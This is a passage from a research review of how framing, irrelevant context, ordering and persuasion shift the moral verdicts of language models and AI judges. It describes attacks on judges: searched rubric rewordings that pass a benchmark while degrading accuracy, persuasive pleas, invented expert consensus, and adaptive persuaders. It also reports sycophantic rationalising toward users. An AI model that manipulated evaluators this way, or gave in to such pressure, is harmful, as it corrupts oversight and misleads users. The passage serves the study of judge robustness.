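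Testing a model on an action it supports is one way to separate these explanations. A model that ignores "not" would agree with both statements, while one with a habit of disagreeing would reject both. The companion paper, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), includes such a case, about a soldier ordered to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small open models always agreed that he should fire and always disagreed that he should not. These answers are perfectly consistent by the paper's own scoring, although Elkins and Chun interpret them as ignoring the negation. Neither explanation fits this dilemma, so the failure must depend on the content as well as the grammar.

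In the companion paper, Elkins and Chun also had people read 198 of the responses in full. The agree-or-disagree scoring had counted 102 of these as endorsements, but in 39 of those the model did not support the action. Often it had chosen "disagree" and then argued for the opposite view. The required format made this more likely because the models had to state a decision before giving reasons. Using the human ratings, Elkins and Chun estimate that support for the action, pooled over all the models, was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not". Opposite changes in different models may partly cancel out in these figures, but the figures are not evidence that negation makes models much more favourable to the action.

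The logic also has a gap, which Elkins and Chun acknowledge. Someone who thinks an action is permissible but not required can consistently reject both "should" and "should not". This hardly matters, since only one of the 198 responses expressed that view. Noise doesn't explain the result either. The highest of four measured rates will exceed the lowest by chance even if wording has no effect, but correcting for this lowered the models' scores by only 0.02 to 0.11.

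### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

A change of wording sometimes affects whether a model answers at all. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that an OpenAI reasoning model was more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person for five in the trolley problem. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with varied prompts. The original prompt only named the problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, GPT-4o said yes 99% of the time.

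Under the original prompt, GPT-4o said no only 17% of the time and refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time, so it had not changed from opposing the act to supporting it. Counting refusals as another verdict when calculating the flip rate would classify most of these changes as moral reversals, while excluding refusals would discard most of the data. Himmelreich concludes that requests for personal advice trigger GPT-4o's safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also said yes every time when the prompt described the scenario in full and kept the original question.

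The two questions also differ in meaning, since an act can be permissible without being something you should do. This may matter in the footbridge version, where the only way to save the five is to push someone to their death. GPT-4o-mini said yes at most 7% of the time when Himmelreich asked whether to push, but 92% of the time when he asked whether pushing was permissible. Those answers are compatible in principle. However, GPT-4o-mini also said yes in the lever case under a prompt that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers may not reflect any view of the case.

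Himmelreich also found that a model's answers can shift between days, which repeated runs on one day can't detect. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o answered yes to the original prompt 30% of the time. Nine days later, the same version of the model answered yes to the same prompt 14% of the time, although its answers were stable within each session. He suspects that OpenAI had changed the software around the model. To measure a noise floor properly, researchers should therefore run the original and altered prompts at the same time, in mixed order.

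Some newer models now agree on the lever case. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), all five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged pulling the lever permissible when asked whether "you" should do it.

### Labels on the options

Renaming the options in a dilemma can change a model's choice, even though the facts and the question stay the same. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) used dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which must kill one of two groups. When the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B switched its choice in 53% of dilemmas, Llama 3 8B in 36% and Llama 3.1 70B in 20%. The paper did not measure how often choices change when the same prompt is repeated, but replacing the separators in the prompt changed only 11% of the largest model's choices,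 so random variation can't account for all of the 20%.

A preference for a label can also look like a moral preference. When the options were labeled with letters, Llama 2 nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. In a standard analysis, it still appeared to strongly value some kinds of people over others, because the program that generated the dilemmas had placed certain groups mostly in the second option. For example, about three-quarters of the options that spared women rather than men came second. When Oh and Demberg rewrote the program to balance the options, many of the apparent values changed.

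The largest model's choices were much more stable when the decision was easier. Seven changes to the prompt's wording and format flipped an average of 22% of its choices when the groups differed only in size, compared with 70% when the groups differed only in gender. When one option killed people and the other killed nobody, it chose correctly 99% of the time with numbered cases and 94% with lettered ones. These models are old, but the pattern supports the idea that choices flip when the model only slightly prefers one option. A model with no real preference between two groups has to choose on some other basis, such as the options' labels.

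Framing can also change answers to factual questions. *FramingQA* (2026) gives models the same evidence from law, medicine, finance and robotics, but words the question around either the correct answer or a wrong one. The models often answered inconsistently. A framing effect in a moral test is therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to values.

### Changes that also move people

Some variations are deliberately less neutral. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tests 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to prevent harm, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. The researchers spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the family of the person deciding. Psychologists have found that each of these changes influences people.

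Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Option labels can't explain this, because the researchers averaged each result over three question formats and both orders of the options. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found similar shifts of 12 points for family, 11 for vivid suffering and 8 for consequences. Most models, by contrast, responded most strongly to consequences.

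Whether these shifts are errors depends on the variation. Replacing strangers with family changes the facts. People who think we have special duties to relatives, as many do, should give a different answer, while strict impartialists should not. Describing "terrified screams" is closer to framing, since readers can assume that hostages are terrified, but they might also infer from the description that the suffering is worse than usual. Stating that killing the leader would "prevent greater loss of life" is the clearest case of framing if the original story already implied it. In that case, a judge that changes its answer either overlooked an obvious consequence the first time or gave it too much weight the second time.

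People's judgments also shift with framing. A model that shifts as people do is correct by the human-panel standard, but by the invariance standard both the model and the people may be wrong. The models' shifts didn't match people's very closely. Even for the models that agreed best with people on the original dilemmas, the correlation between their shifts and people's across dilemmas ranged from about −0.1 to 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 20 dilemmas, but they suggest that framing often changes models' and people's judgments on different dilemmas.

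### Rewording the judge's instructions

An AI judge's rubric, the written criteria it must apply, also frames the question. Someone who can edit the rubric may be able to change the verdicts without changing the answers or the model. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied pairwise judges of helpfulness and harmlessness. They searched for natural-sounding rewordings of the rubric that preserved the judge's accuracy on the benchmark a developer would check but lowered its agreement with people on other questions.

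The largest effect was on harmlessness. Rewording the rubric raised accuracy on the benchmark from 69% to 71% but lowered it on the other questions from 83% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. For helpfulness, the largest loss was 9.5 points. Rewriting the rubric without feedback on the results lowered accuracy by only 2 to 5 points, so most of the larger losses came from the search. Rubrics tuned against one judge usually also lowered the accuracy of two others.

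The reworded rubrics looked reasonable but gave the criteria different weights. A careful reader might not notice the change, and in blind comparisons, human and AI reviewers preferred them to the originals. One rubric treated not engaging with a request as the safest response, so the judge preferred refusals even when the question was harmless.

This attack goes beyond strict framing, because changing the rubric's weights also slightly changes the question. A judge that prefers refusals under a reweighted rubric may be following it correctly, in which case the mistake is in the rubric. Either way, the judge disagrees with people, and the developer cannot tell from the benchmark. Ding and colleagues also checked each rubric against a second benchmark, which reduced the damage in three of their four tests but left the 28-point loss in harmlessness unchanged.

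## Irrelevant context, order and length of conversation

An attacker can leave the story and the question unchanged but put something unrelated before the story, give the same reasons in a different order, or spread those reasons over several messages. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about the effect of unrelated additions. One found that distractors, additions that give no reason for changing the judgment, shifted some verdicts by up to 48 percentage points, while the other found almost no effect.

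### Unpleasant stories before a moral question

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) took the idea for *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* from psychology experiments in which people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics dispute how sound those experiments were. The researchers selected 30 short stories and 30 photographs that people in earlier studies had rated for pleasantness. In one pleasant story, you read the newspaper over coffee on a Saturday morning. In a neutral one, you untangle your hair after a party, and in an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve at a train station. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their usual duties.

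Shaw and colleagues put each story before moral questions from three collections. MoralChoice has 687 clear-cut choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 hard dilemmas. From Norm Bank they took 500 everyday situations, which the models had to call good, acceptable or wrong. The third collection was 250 posts from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. They tested three small open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer, which can reveal a shift too small to change the verdict.

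| Model | Right action in clear-cut choices: no story | Neutral stories | Unpleasant stories | "It's wrong" in Norm Bank: no story | Neutral stories | Unpleasant stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.5% | 97.8% | 95.5% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.1% | 66.0% | 44.2% | 51.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.3% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 56.2% | 43.1% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 86.5% |

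On clear-cut choices, Llama dropped 30 points, while the other three models dropped between 1 and 3. Neutral stories alone caused 21 points of Llama's drop, so most of it came from having any story there, and the stories' unpleasantness added the other 9.

The everyday verdicts moved much further, and in every model. After an unpleasant story, Gemma called almost everything wrong. The story's mood may have affected its verdicts on the situations, or Gemma may have been judging the drunk man in the story instead. The second possibility is realistic because this test put the story in the system message, next to the instructions. The researchers assigned the verdicts to random letters, so a preference for certain letters could enlarge the shifts in single cases but couldn't push the average towards "wrong".

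On the Reddit posts, the effects did not all go in the same direction. Unpleasant stories lowered Qwen's probability of blaming only the narrator from 55% to 37% and raised GPT-4.1's from 8% to 12%.

Photographs had weaker effects than text. The researchers tested photographs only on MoralChoice and partly with different models, but they tested two models with both kinds of distractor. On clear-cut choices, unpleasant text shifted Gemma's probabilities by an average of 3.3 points and unpleasant photographs by 2.5. For an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 7.4 and 3.1. On hard dilemmas, photographs still shifted the three tested models by 7 to 17 points.

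### A cheerful remark in the middle of a conversation

Tennant and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 200 dilemmas. Half were everyday problems and half were situations that an AI agent might face. Each dilemma had 60 versions, which differ in the order of the reasons, the number of messages, the user's stated opinion and any new information, so the four models produced

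$$200 \times 60 \times 4 = 48{,}000$$

conversations. In one dilemma, the user needs supplies for a charity event and can only afford goods made in sweatshops. The user gives a reason for buying them and a reason against, hears the model's advice, and finally asks, "So what do I do?" In the distractor version, the user first remarks on the gorgeous weather. Gemini 3.1 Pro chatted about the sunshine, wrote "Back to the tough decision!" and recommended buying the supplies.

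A language model scored each piece of advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). On a sample, its scores exactly matched human raters' scores 86% of the time. The cheerful remark changed the average score by between −0.027 and +0.007, depending on the model. Because a small study can miss a larger difference, the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which confirmed that every model's average change was within 0.2 of zero, the limit they had set in advance.

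By contrast, relevant new constraints, such as a tight deadline, moved the average score by up to 0.66. Claude Opus 4.6 was the least responsive, and in the AI-agent dilemmas its score moved by only about 0.15 when the new constraint favoured acting. In one everyday conversation, its response included a complaint that the user kept adding obstacles to justify doing nothing. Treating new constraints as excuses would make a model harder to manipulate with invented facts, but also slower to respond when the facts are true.

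### Why the two results differ

The studies differ in at least five ways.

| | Shaw and colleagues | Tennant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three small open models and GPT-4.1 | Four frontier models |
| Distractor | A paragraph about something that happens to "you" | One cheerful remark |
| Position | Before the moral question | After the model's first advice |
| Answer | A verdict straight away | Free advice, after reasoning |
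| Measure | Change in an answer's probability, with and without its direction | Average change in the strength of advice, with its direction |

Model size may explain why irrelevant emotional context sways some models more than others, and *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) provides some support for this. The study added phrases such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to descriptions of contested acts, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one. Seven models rated how acceptable each act was from 1 to 7. Positive emotions raised Qwen3-8B's ratings by an average of 1.21 points, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. For GPT-5.1, the shifts were 0.12 and 0.24.

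Saim and Jiang also tested whether emotions could reverse a model's correct ordering of reasonable and unreasonable claims. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. They gave the reasonable and unreasonable claims in each group the same emotion, so a uniform change in the ratings couldn't reverse their order. Negative emotions still reversed it in 20% of groups for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3 70B and 3% for GPT-5.1.

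These emotions aren't always irrelevant, since someone who feels remorse has at least recognised a problem. Four people who rated 100 of the situations gave slightly higher ratings when either kind of emotion was included, by 0.20 and 0.25 points. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' pattern, but they had only four raters, and one of them did show it. The people's average shifts were also about as large as GPT-5.1's.

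Model size can't fully explain sensitivity to distractors. In tests by Shaw and colleagues, unpleasant stories shifted Qwen3's clear-cut choices by 17 points at 0.6 billion parameters and 1.5 points at 32 billion, but they shifted Gemma 3's by 3 points at 4 billion and 11 points at 27 billion. Even a strong model can be very sensitive in some tests. GPT-4.1 lost almost nothing on clear-cut choices, but its probability of answering "wrong" on Norm Bank rose by more than 31 points.

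Reasoning before answering might help, and all four frontier models did it. Shaw and colleagues tried it only with Qwen3-4B, where unpleasant stories shifted clear-cut choices by 5.3 points with reasoning and 5.0 without. In one case, the model reasoned that a bad experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and influenced their decision. That is a sensible way to predict what a person would do, and the question "Which of the following would you do?" can partly be read as asking for such a prediction. Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context didn't reliably help either. Neither study turned reasoning on and off in a frontier model, so their data can't separate the effect of reasoning from those of size and newer training.

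The distractors also differed in strength. A remark about the weather is short and pleasant, and the user makes it after the model has already given advice. In an earlier test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva made similarly trivial edits to Reddit posts, and GPT-4.1's flip rate was only slightly above its noise floor. On such posts, pleasant and neutral stories shifted GPT-4.1's probability of clearing the narrator by about 2 points and unpleasant ones by 12, although the 12-point shift varied too much to be statistically significant. On Norm Bank, however, pleasant stories also had a large effect, raising GPT-4.1's probability of answering "good" from 13% to 28%.

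The results also depend on whether the average counts the direction of each change, because opposite changes then cancel out. On the hard dilemmas in MoralChoice, stories changed GPT-4.1's average probability of choosing the first action by only 1 or 2 points, but shifted individual probabilities by 10 or 11 points. Shaw and colleagues call the model sensitive, but it would look robust if judged by the average that counts direction.

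Tennant and colleagues report the average with direction, but their standard errors also reveal how much the change varied between dilemmas. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard error was 0.012 over 200 dilemmas, so the standard deviation was

$$0.012 \times \sqrt{200} \approx 0.17$$

For GPT-5.4 Pro, the typical shift was about 0.09. On a scale from −1 to 1, these typical shifts are 4% to 9% of the full range, not far below GPT-4.1's 10 points. The comparison is rough because strength of advice isn't a probability and the figure for each dilemma averages at least 12 conversations, which smooths out individual changes.

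So the choice of measure probably explains much of the apparent disagreement on hard dilemmas. It doesn't explain the result on Norm Bank, where GPT-4.1 moved strongly in one direction. Other possible explanations are the newer models, their reasoning, and the length, mood and position of the distractor, but the two studies differ in all of these. Researchers could separate the effects by putting the unpleasant stories before the 200 dilemmas and running the frontier models with and without reasoning.

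### Relevant details among irrelevant ones

Irrelevant context can also do harm by hiding what matters, even when it doesn't push a verdict in any direction. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this. In the first, six models and a group of lay people read 12 moral stories from published research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what other information would be useful. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted their choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.

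Four of the six models beat the lay people at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with a score 0.33 above theirs, so the formula gives its answer a 58% chance of beating theirs. None of the models did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

The second experiment used 12 new stories that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. No model beat the lay people at identifying the features, and three did significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 0.14 above them to 0.35 below, which gives it a 41% chance of beating them. GPT-4o, OpenAI o1 and Llama 3.3 were not detectably different from the lay people, and neither were the professional philosophers whom the researchers had added as a more demanding comparison.

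Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests overestimate models because the tests do the hardest part of the task for them. That is plausible, but the two experiments used different stories. The published stories may have been in the models' training data, whereas the new ones were not and also lacked the loaded words that might have alerted a model. Testing each new story with and without its irrelevant details would show how much the details matter. The human answers were also the best of several for each story, while each model was judged on its first answer. This selection favors people in both experiments, so it can't easily explain the reversal, but it does make the models' deficit in the second experiment look larger.

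### The order of the reasons

Tennant and colleagues gave models the same reason for acting and the same reason against, in both orders, and counted how often the advice changed sides. This flip rate was 13% to 22%, depending on the model. A flip rate counts changes in both directions, while the result for small talk is an average in which opposite changes cancel out, so comparing the two figures does not show that order matters far more than small talk.

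The researchers also did not measure how often results flip when the order stays the same. They ran each conversation once, at the setting that minimises randomness, but commercial models can still vary slightly at that setting, and the automatic scorer makes some mistakes. Some of the flips would therefore have happened without any change in order.

But noise can't explain why all four models tended to give more weight to whichever reason came last. This recency effect on their average advice was statistically significant only when the two reasons came in separate messages. The strongest order effect in this experiment is also the easiest to defend, because the order of separate messages can be informative.

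Pairwise judges of quality can be much worse, even within a single message. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. GPT-OSS-120b contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. Random choice would give 50%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistency rates of 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3 4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

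Judges don't all favour the same position. Earlier studies mostly found a preference for the first answer. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which showed each pair in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second answer both times for 794 pairs and the first answer both times for one.

Stronger judges generally have less of this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. The difference ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. Opposite errors in different pairs cancel out in this measure too.

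Order also affects people's judgments, as the trolley experiment with philosophers showed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes it as unsettled whether such effects are larger in models. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared judgments across several professions and found that presentation order had large effects on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o but no significant effect in earlier data from about 600 people. This comparison covers one task and two older models, so it doesn't settle the general question.

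### One message or several

Tennant and colleagues also compared giving the model both reasons in one message with giving them in two. This flipped 10% to 24% of judgments, again without a noise floor. Splitting the reasons lengthens the conversation, but it also means the model gives advice after seeing only the first reason, and that advice becomes part of the input for its next answer. A version in which the model gave no advice until it had both reasons would separate the two effects.

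Earlier questions can also change later answers. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations about dilemmas in healthcare, including which of two patients should receive treatment. The models chose to decide at random 83% of the time when all the questions were in one conversation, but 64% of the time when each question had its own conversation. Random choice was still the most common answer in separate conversations, and the study's main patterns held.

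Models also do worse in long conversations on tasks unrelated to ethics. Tennant and colleagues cite research in which spreading the necessary information over several messages lowered models' performance on tasks with checkable answers by up to 40%. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) describes similar findings from other studies. The effect on moral advice may therefore be at least partly due to a general difficulty with long conversations.

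In another set of versions, the user stated an opinion before the model had given any advice. The researchers fixed the model's first reply as "Well, what do you think you should do?" and had the user answer either that they should act or that they should not. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro moved towards the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale 2 units long, so the largest average shift was 6.5% of the scale's range. On individual dilemmas the shift was as large as 1.5, enough to turn a clear yes into a clear no. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift.

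The models' justifications changed too. When the user had stated a preference, an automatic check found more language rationalising it, especially in the model's next reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, advised an artist to think of a conventional job as a "patron" instead of as giving up. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy, in which a model adapts its reasons as well as its verdict to what the user seems to want. The check also flagged some replies to users who had expressed no opinion, so models sometimes rationalise a choice unprompted.

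## Persuasion and the user's stated opinion

Tennant and colleagues found that when users just stated an opinion, the advice they received shifted by up to 6.5% of the scale on average. People who want a different verdict usually go further and argue for it, which they can't do with an image classifier. Arguing can exploit a judge's flaws, but it can also use the ability to change a verdict in response to a good reason, which every good judge needs.

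Persuasion is not always an attack, because the persuader may give a good reason. They may also give a reason that sounds good but doesn't support the conclusion, or apply pressure without giving any reason, for example by citing an authority, flattering the judge, claiming that everyone agrees or repeating the demand.

Suppose Ana throws away soup her flatmate left in the fridge, and a judge blames Ana. She then adds one sentence to her account.

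| Ana's plea | Kind of persuasion | What a sound judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| "It had been there for three weeks and was covered in mould." | Good reason | Blame Ana less, if the claim is true |
| "She never told me not to throw it away, so she had agreed to it." | Specious reason | Keep the verdict, because failing to forbid something isn't agreeing to it |
| "Everyone I've asked is on my side, and one of them is a lawyer." | Pressure | Keep the verdict, because the friends' reasons are missing and they probably heard only Ana's side |

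A judge that reads only Ana's account can't check the mould, but it can make its verdict conditional by answering that she did nothing wrong if the soup had gone off. Reasons and pressure can also overlap. A lawyer's opinion is evidence on a point of law, and agreement among several people is evidence if they know the facts and made up their minds separately. In most of the experiments on pressure, however, the researchers invented the experts and majorities.

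### Flattery and pity in a maths solution

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether pressure changes the scores judges give in mathematics, where it should make no difference. They took up to 100 problems from each of six benchmarks and had GPT-4o write a flawed solution to each problem. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added plea. The table shows the average change in score across the six benchmarks for two of the judges.

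| Appeal | Claim added to the solution | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved of such reasoning before | +5% | +2% |
| Reciprocity | The effort deserves a fair return | +3% | +2% |
| Identity | A judge that values logic will agree | +5% | 0% |
| Authority | An expert has checked the solution | +5% | −1% |
| Flattery | The judge is expert enough to see its merits | +1% | −1% |
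| Pity | The author worked under difficult conditions | −1% | −2% |
| Majority | About 93% of people agree | +1% | −5% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable, but they count any rise in the average score as a successful attack. GPT-4o's score rose in only 14 of 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark, fewer than the 21 expected by chance if the appeals had no effect. On average, the appeals lowered its scores slightly. It may have treated a claim like "93% of people agree" as a warning sign, although adding the claim didn't make the solution worse.

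The increases were also small. The largest for either model was GPT-3.5's, which already scored flawed solutions 3.88 out of 5 without persuasion and scored them 4.19 with it. Combining two appeals had more effect, and one score given by the open model Qwen2.5-14B rose by 10.6%, from 3.02 to 3.34.

The same model also compared pairs of solutions, with a plea in only one of them. The consistency appeal raised that solution's share of wins from 36% to 42%, while the other solution's share fell only from 41% to 40.5%. Nearly all the gain came from pairs that the judge had previously called a tie. Telling the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion partly worked against some appeals, including consistency and pity, but not against identity or reciprocity. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make it easier to persuade, because it often included the plea in its reasoning.

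### Challenging a verdict

People can try to sway a judge model in the text it assesses, or they can dispute its verdict afterwards. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested the effect of disputing verdicts on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which each compared the quality of 100 pairs of chatbot answers. Repeating the question changed 1% of verdicts, and neutrally asking the judge to reconsider changed none. Challenges in favour of the rejected answer reversed 49%. These challenges expressed doubt, offered evidence or said that experts disagreed. The appeal to experts was the most effective, reversing 74% of verdicts.

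In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to recommend without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half the challenges supported the verdict. The judges changed 19% of their verdicts but chose the recommended answer slightly less often than after a neutral request (49% compared with 51%), so roughly as many reversals must have gone against the recommendation as with it. The judges seem to have often treated a challenge as a sign of a mistake, whichever answer it recommended. The first test couldn't reveal this because every reversal in it was towards the recommended answer.

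Newer models have the same weakness to varying degrees. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged whether chatbot exchanges were harmful, whether remarks were toxic, how evasive answers to political questions were, and whether an AI had written a text. Except for detecting AI-written text, these tasks are value judgments or close to them, although they resemble content moderation more than moral dilemmas.

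After each verdict, the researchers challenged the judge up to ten times. They used five kinds of challenge. Four followed a fixed script, and in the fifth, another language model wrote each new challenge to fit the conversation so far. The table gives the share of verdicts that had changed after one challenge and after ten. On the five-point scale, only a move of at least two points counts as a change.

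| Challenge | Two-way verdict: after 1 | After 10 | Five-point scale: after 1 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14% | 27% | 0.5% | 12% |
| Counterargument | 19% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| Expert authority | 22% | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Invented consensus | 32% | 44% | 22% | 40% |
| Adaptive persuader | 31% | 55% | 10% | 45% |

Telling the judge that three independent reviewers disagreed changed far more verdicts than a counterargument did, even though the reviewers were invented and the judge was given no argument to assess. The low figures in the counterargument row aren't necessarily a fault, because a judge may be right to reject a weak counterargument. Repeating a mild challenge more than twice had little further effect.

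The adaptive persuader kept winning over more judges throughout the ten turns. The study's headline figures for it are higher, at 62% to 91% depending on the task, probably because they count a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded. As the persuader, Claude Opus 4.6 changed 70% of its own verdicts and 47% of those from other companies' models, while Grok 4.1 with reasoning changed 19% of its own and 36% of other companies'.

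Simple repetition and other meaningless changes altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model, but a low rate didn't mean that a model would resist pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, yet it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure. The first scripted challenge changed an average of 32% of GPT-5's verdicts but only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

The researchers had chosen items for their difficulty. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, the scripted challenges changed verdicts less often, by 5 to 13 percentage points, but the adaptive persuader's success rate was 70% on both samples. For that dataset at least, the persuader's success doesn't depend on borderline cases.

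### Both sides of the same quarrel

A user can also influence a verdict just by being the one who tells the story. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts. In each, readers had judged that the narrator was not at fault. The researchers had GPT-4o retell each conflict from the other party's side. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother describes a much-needed night out with colleagues.

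Eleven models judged each version separately. On average they cleared both narrators in 48% of conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B. Cheng and colleagues call this moral sycophancy, because the models appear to side with whoever is asking.

Some of these double acquittals are weaker evidence of sycophancy than they appear, because the retelling may leave out whatever made the other party guilty. Clearing that party would then be reasonable given the story the model received. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a short student project, found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points but left it substantial.

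A generally lenient judge would also clear both parties often, even if it had no wish to please the user. If it cleared 70% of narrators at random, it would clear both sides in

$$0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$$

of conflicts, about the average that Cheng and colleagues measured. They also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer one of the parties, which helps to separate leniency from flattery. GPT-4o's rate of clearing both sides fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's stayed almost the same, at 67% and 68%. GPT-4o's expressions of sympathy did depend on who was asking. It validated the feelings of both parties in 69% of conflicts when they spoke for themselves, but in 29% when someone else told their story. The verdicts therefore seem to owe more to leniency, or to the slant of each story, than to a desire to please the user. The narrators' self-justifications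 that backfired in the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva also fit poorly with a simple desire to please.

Models from 2026 still clear both sides, and the rate depends on how people reach them. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 of the same pairs to four models. They used both the programming interface that developers use (the API) and the consumer apps, and this is how often each model cleared both narrators:

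| Model | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Random variation can't explain these differences, because three runs in the apps gave nearly identical rates. Companies often add hidden instructions to their apps, for instance to make a chatbot warmer, but Klem and Peters couldn't determine whether these caused the differences. Researchers usually test models through the API, so for three of these four models such tests would understate how often ordinary users are told they were right.

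### A judge that cannot be argued with

A judge that never reconsiders would be immune to persuasion, but nobody could correct its mistakes by arguing with it. Some judges are already too closed to argument on certain topics. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues asked 15 models to rate how persuasive arguments were, regardless of whether the models agreed with them. Bare assertions that matched a model's beliefs could score 6 or 7 out of 7, while well-made arguments for the opposite view scored 1 or 2. A judge may therefore dismiss a good argument even if it gives in to three imaginary reviewers.

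Openness to challenge is only useful if the judge gives up wrong verdicts much more readily than right ones. Let a be the share of verdicts that are right to begin with, c the chance that a challenge corrects a wrong verdict, and h the chance that it overturns a right one. If someone challenges every two-way verdict, accuracy improves only when

$$\frac{c}{h} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

In the first test by Dutta and Moharir, 68% of verdicts initially matched human preferences. Challenges corrected 54% of the wrong verdicts and overturned 45% of the right ones, a ratio of 1.2. Out of 100 verdicts, about 31 changed from right to wrong and about 17 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell to roughly 55%. Challenges would have improved accuracy only if the ratio had been above 2.1. The required ratio rises with the judge's initial accuracy, and a judge that is right 90% of the time would need a ratio above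 9.

The same arithmetic helps interpret the finding that most reversals are harmful. In this test, 64% of reversals were harmful, but random reversals would have been harmful 68% of the time, because 68% of the verdicts were right to begin with. The judges were therefore slightly more likely to reverse a wrong verdict than a right one. *Jagged Judges* reports that between 56% and 63% of changes under scripted challenges moved away from the correct label, as did 70% under the adaptive persuader. These figures alone don't show that judges are especially susceptible to bad arguments, because they also depend on how many verdicts were right at the start.

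The condition is easier to meet if people challenge only the verdicts they think are wrong. An attacker has no reason to be selective, so developers need a way for the judge to tell good challenges from bad ones.

One option is to check the reason independently. Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring a judge to identify a substantive mistake before it changes its verdict, but they haven't tested this. Asking the same judge to explain itself is unlikely to be enough. When their judges changed a verdict, the new explanation shared little with the old one, which suggests the judges were justifying the reversal after the fact. Hwang and colleagues also found that reasoning before giving a verdict could strengthen a plea's effect.

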